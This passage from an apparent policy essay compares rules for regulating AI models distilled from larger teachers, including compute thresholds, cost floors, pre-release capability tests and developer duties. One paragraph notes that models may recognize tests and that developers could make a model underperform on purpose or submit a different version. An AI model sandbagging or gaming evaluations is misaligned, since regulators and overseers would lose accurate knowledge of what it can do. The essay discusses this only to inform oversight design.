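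Cost is a bigger problem. Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024. If a thorough test cost $10,000, testing the 80,000 Llama versions alone would cost $800 million. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that a first filter must use something easy to measure early, which rules out capability tests.

Tests can also give wrong results because of poor prompting, leaked questions or a model that recognizes the test. Erben and colleagues add that a developer could deliberately make a model underperform, or submit a different version from the one it releases. With open weights, the regulator can at least detect a switch by comparing the published file with the one it tested.

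The two kinds of error have different consequences. If a test wrongly fails a safe student, the developer can improve the evidence and try again. If it wrongly passes a dangerous one, nobody can recall the weights. Let $p$ be the probability that a student is dangerous after it has passed the test, $H$ the harm from releasing a dangerous student and $B$ the benefit of releasing a safe one. Release is worthwhile only if

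$$pH < (1-p)B, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the regulator should allow release only when $p$ is below 1%. Whether a pass is good enough then depends partly on how likely the student was to be dangerous beforehand. Suppose the test catches 80% of dangerous students and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and that students of frontier teachers are five times as likely to be dangerous as other students:

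| Out of 1,000 students | Frontier teacher | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 50 | 10 |
| Dangerous, but pass the test | 10 | 2 |
| Safe and pass the test | 855 | 891 |
| Chance that a student that passes is dangerous | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why it can still matter which teacher a student was distilled from, even when a test is available. Passing the same test would justify releasing one of the other students, but a frontier teacher's student would need a more sensitive test.

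### Combining the rules

Heim and Koessler argue that crude measures of risk should trigger only light, provisional requirements, while more precise measures can justify stricter ones. They also accept precautions based on compute alone if developers can drop them once they prove unnecessary. They were writing about training compute, but their reasoning applies more strongly to teacher compute, which is an even cruder measure. If a student model had a very large teacher, the developer would have to hold it back until it was tested, and could publish it only if the results were acceptable.

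This would work well for the laboratory's model. The company knows the teacher, has the expertise to run the test and loses only time if the student passes. The university would need help with the cost. The unauthorized developer would probably publish without disclosing its teacher or running a test.

Erben and colleagues propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This could help here because the regulator wouldn't have to identify the teacher first. But the check relies on performance results, which outsiders often can't obtain until the model is public. By then the regulator could punish the developer but not retrieve the weights.

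A cost floor would exempt the university's fine-tuning. New York's first bill had no floor in its definition of distilled models, and the version the legislature passed set one at $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. But at Heim and Koessler's price, the laboratory's model would cost about $2.1 million to train, so the floor would also exempt a small model that had learned directly from a frontier teacher, which is the kind the clause seemed meant to catch. A $1 million floor would cover the laboratory's model and still exempt the university's fine-tuning, but it would miss an unauthorized student that cost less than that to train.

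Pistillo and Villalobos's lower threshold for distilled models, 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU, would cover all three cases if the count included the base model. Regulators would have to prove only that distillation took place, whereas a teacher-compute rule would also require them to identify the teacher. But the lower threshold would also cover many harmless models, and Erben and colleagues want a higher threshold so that regulators have fewer models to examine. A lower threshold would be more manageable if crossing it triggered a short screening test instead of the full set of duties.

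Legislators could also regulate developers instead of models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, does so in part. It reserves most duties for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and sets higher thresholds for requiring outside assessment by licensed organizations. But a developer must also have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its published safety framework needs to cover only models of that size.

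The bill would therefore not cover the laboratory's small model, even though the laboratory qualified as a large developer. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so they couldn't cover such a model later. Extending a large developer's duties to every model it distills from its own frontier models would close this gap. This would need no forensic work, since the company has records of both models, and it would add no duties for universities.

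The EU's power to designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP works for an exceptional student that officials notice, but few small students are close enough to the frontier to qualify. In addition, the university and the unauthorized developer each only fine-tuned someone else's base model, so under the Commission's usual criterion neither would be a provider with duties under the Act.

The table compares the rules, using the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for the teacher. At the American figure of 10²⁶, the university's teacher would be too small to count.

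| Rule | Laboratory's model | University's student | Unauthorized student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-compute rule | Covered | Covered | Covered if someone can identify the teacher |
| Capability test for every model | Tested before release | Tested before release, at a high cost for the university | Probably tested only after release |
| Teacher compute triggers a test | Tested before release | Tested before release, ideally with public funding | Tested only if officials discover the teacher |
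| Teacher-compute rule with a $5 million floor | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP for distilled models | Covered | Covered | Covered if someone can prove distillation |
| Duties on large developers for all their distilled models | Covered | Not covered | Covered only if the company is large enough |
| EU designation | Possible but unlikely | Unlikely, and the university may not be a provider | Unlikely, and the developer may not be a provider |

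No rule in the table reliably stops the unauthorized student before release. The US Congress is considering a separate bill aimed at such cases, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it unanimously, according to the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank. The center considers the bill a good starting point, partly because a student may gain a frontier model's capabilities without its safeguards. It objects that the bill defines model extraction too broadly, relying heavily on breaches of terms of service.

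That definition is also the wrong test for a release threshold because it depends on how a developer obtained the teacher's answers, not on what the student can do. A developer could violate the law by distilling a closed model into a harmless student, but would not violate it by distilling an open model into a dangerous one.

### When the teacher is already open

Restricting the university's student may seem pointless if anyone can download its more capable teacher. Casper and colleagues make a related argument that compute counts should exclude open resources, which they call a "zero-effort capability floor". Meta reasoned similarly when it released its coding model, CWM.

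The main reply is that a small student is cheaper and easier to use. At four bits per parameter, R1 fills about 336 gigabytes and needs 11 of the gaming cards in Epoch AI's comparison, while DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student fits on one. The cards alone cost roughly $27,500 for R1 and $2,500 for the student. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that compact models on consumer devices create risks that are hard to detect and that rules for high-compute models don't address. Someone who runs a model at home avoids the records that renting a large computer leaves with a cloud provider.

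This reply has limits, because other people with access to the teacher can also make a student, sometimes for a few thousand dollars or less. Blocking the university's release might keep the student from people without the skill to train one, but it would only briefly delay a competent group. The decision to publish the teacher therefore matters more. Before publishing the teacher, its developer could distill it into several common base models and test the resulting students to see what other people could soon build.

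The objection doesn't apply to the laboratory's model or the unauthorized student, because their teachers are closed. Publishing either student could make an ability available for download for the first time. To judge whether it did, a regulator would have to compare the student with existing open models. The result could depend on which models the regulator chose, because a student that adds nothing to what the largest open models can do might still be far more capable than anything else that runs on a single graphics card.
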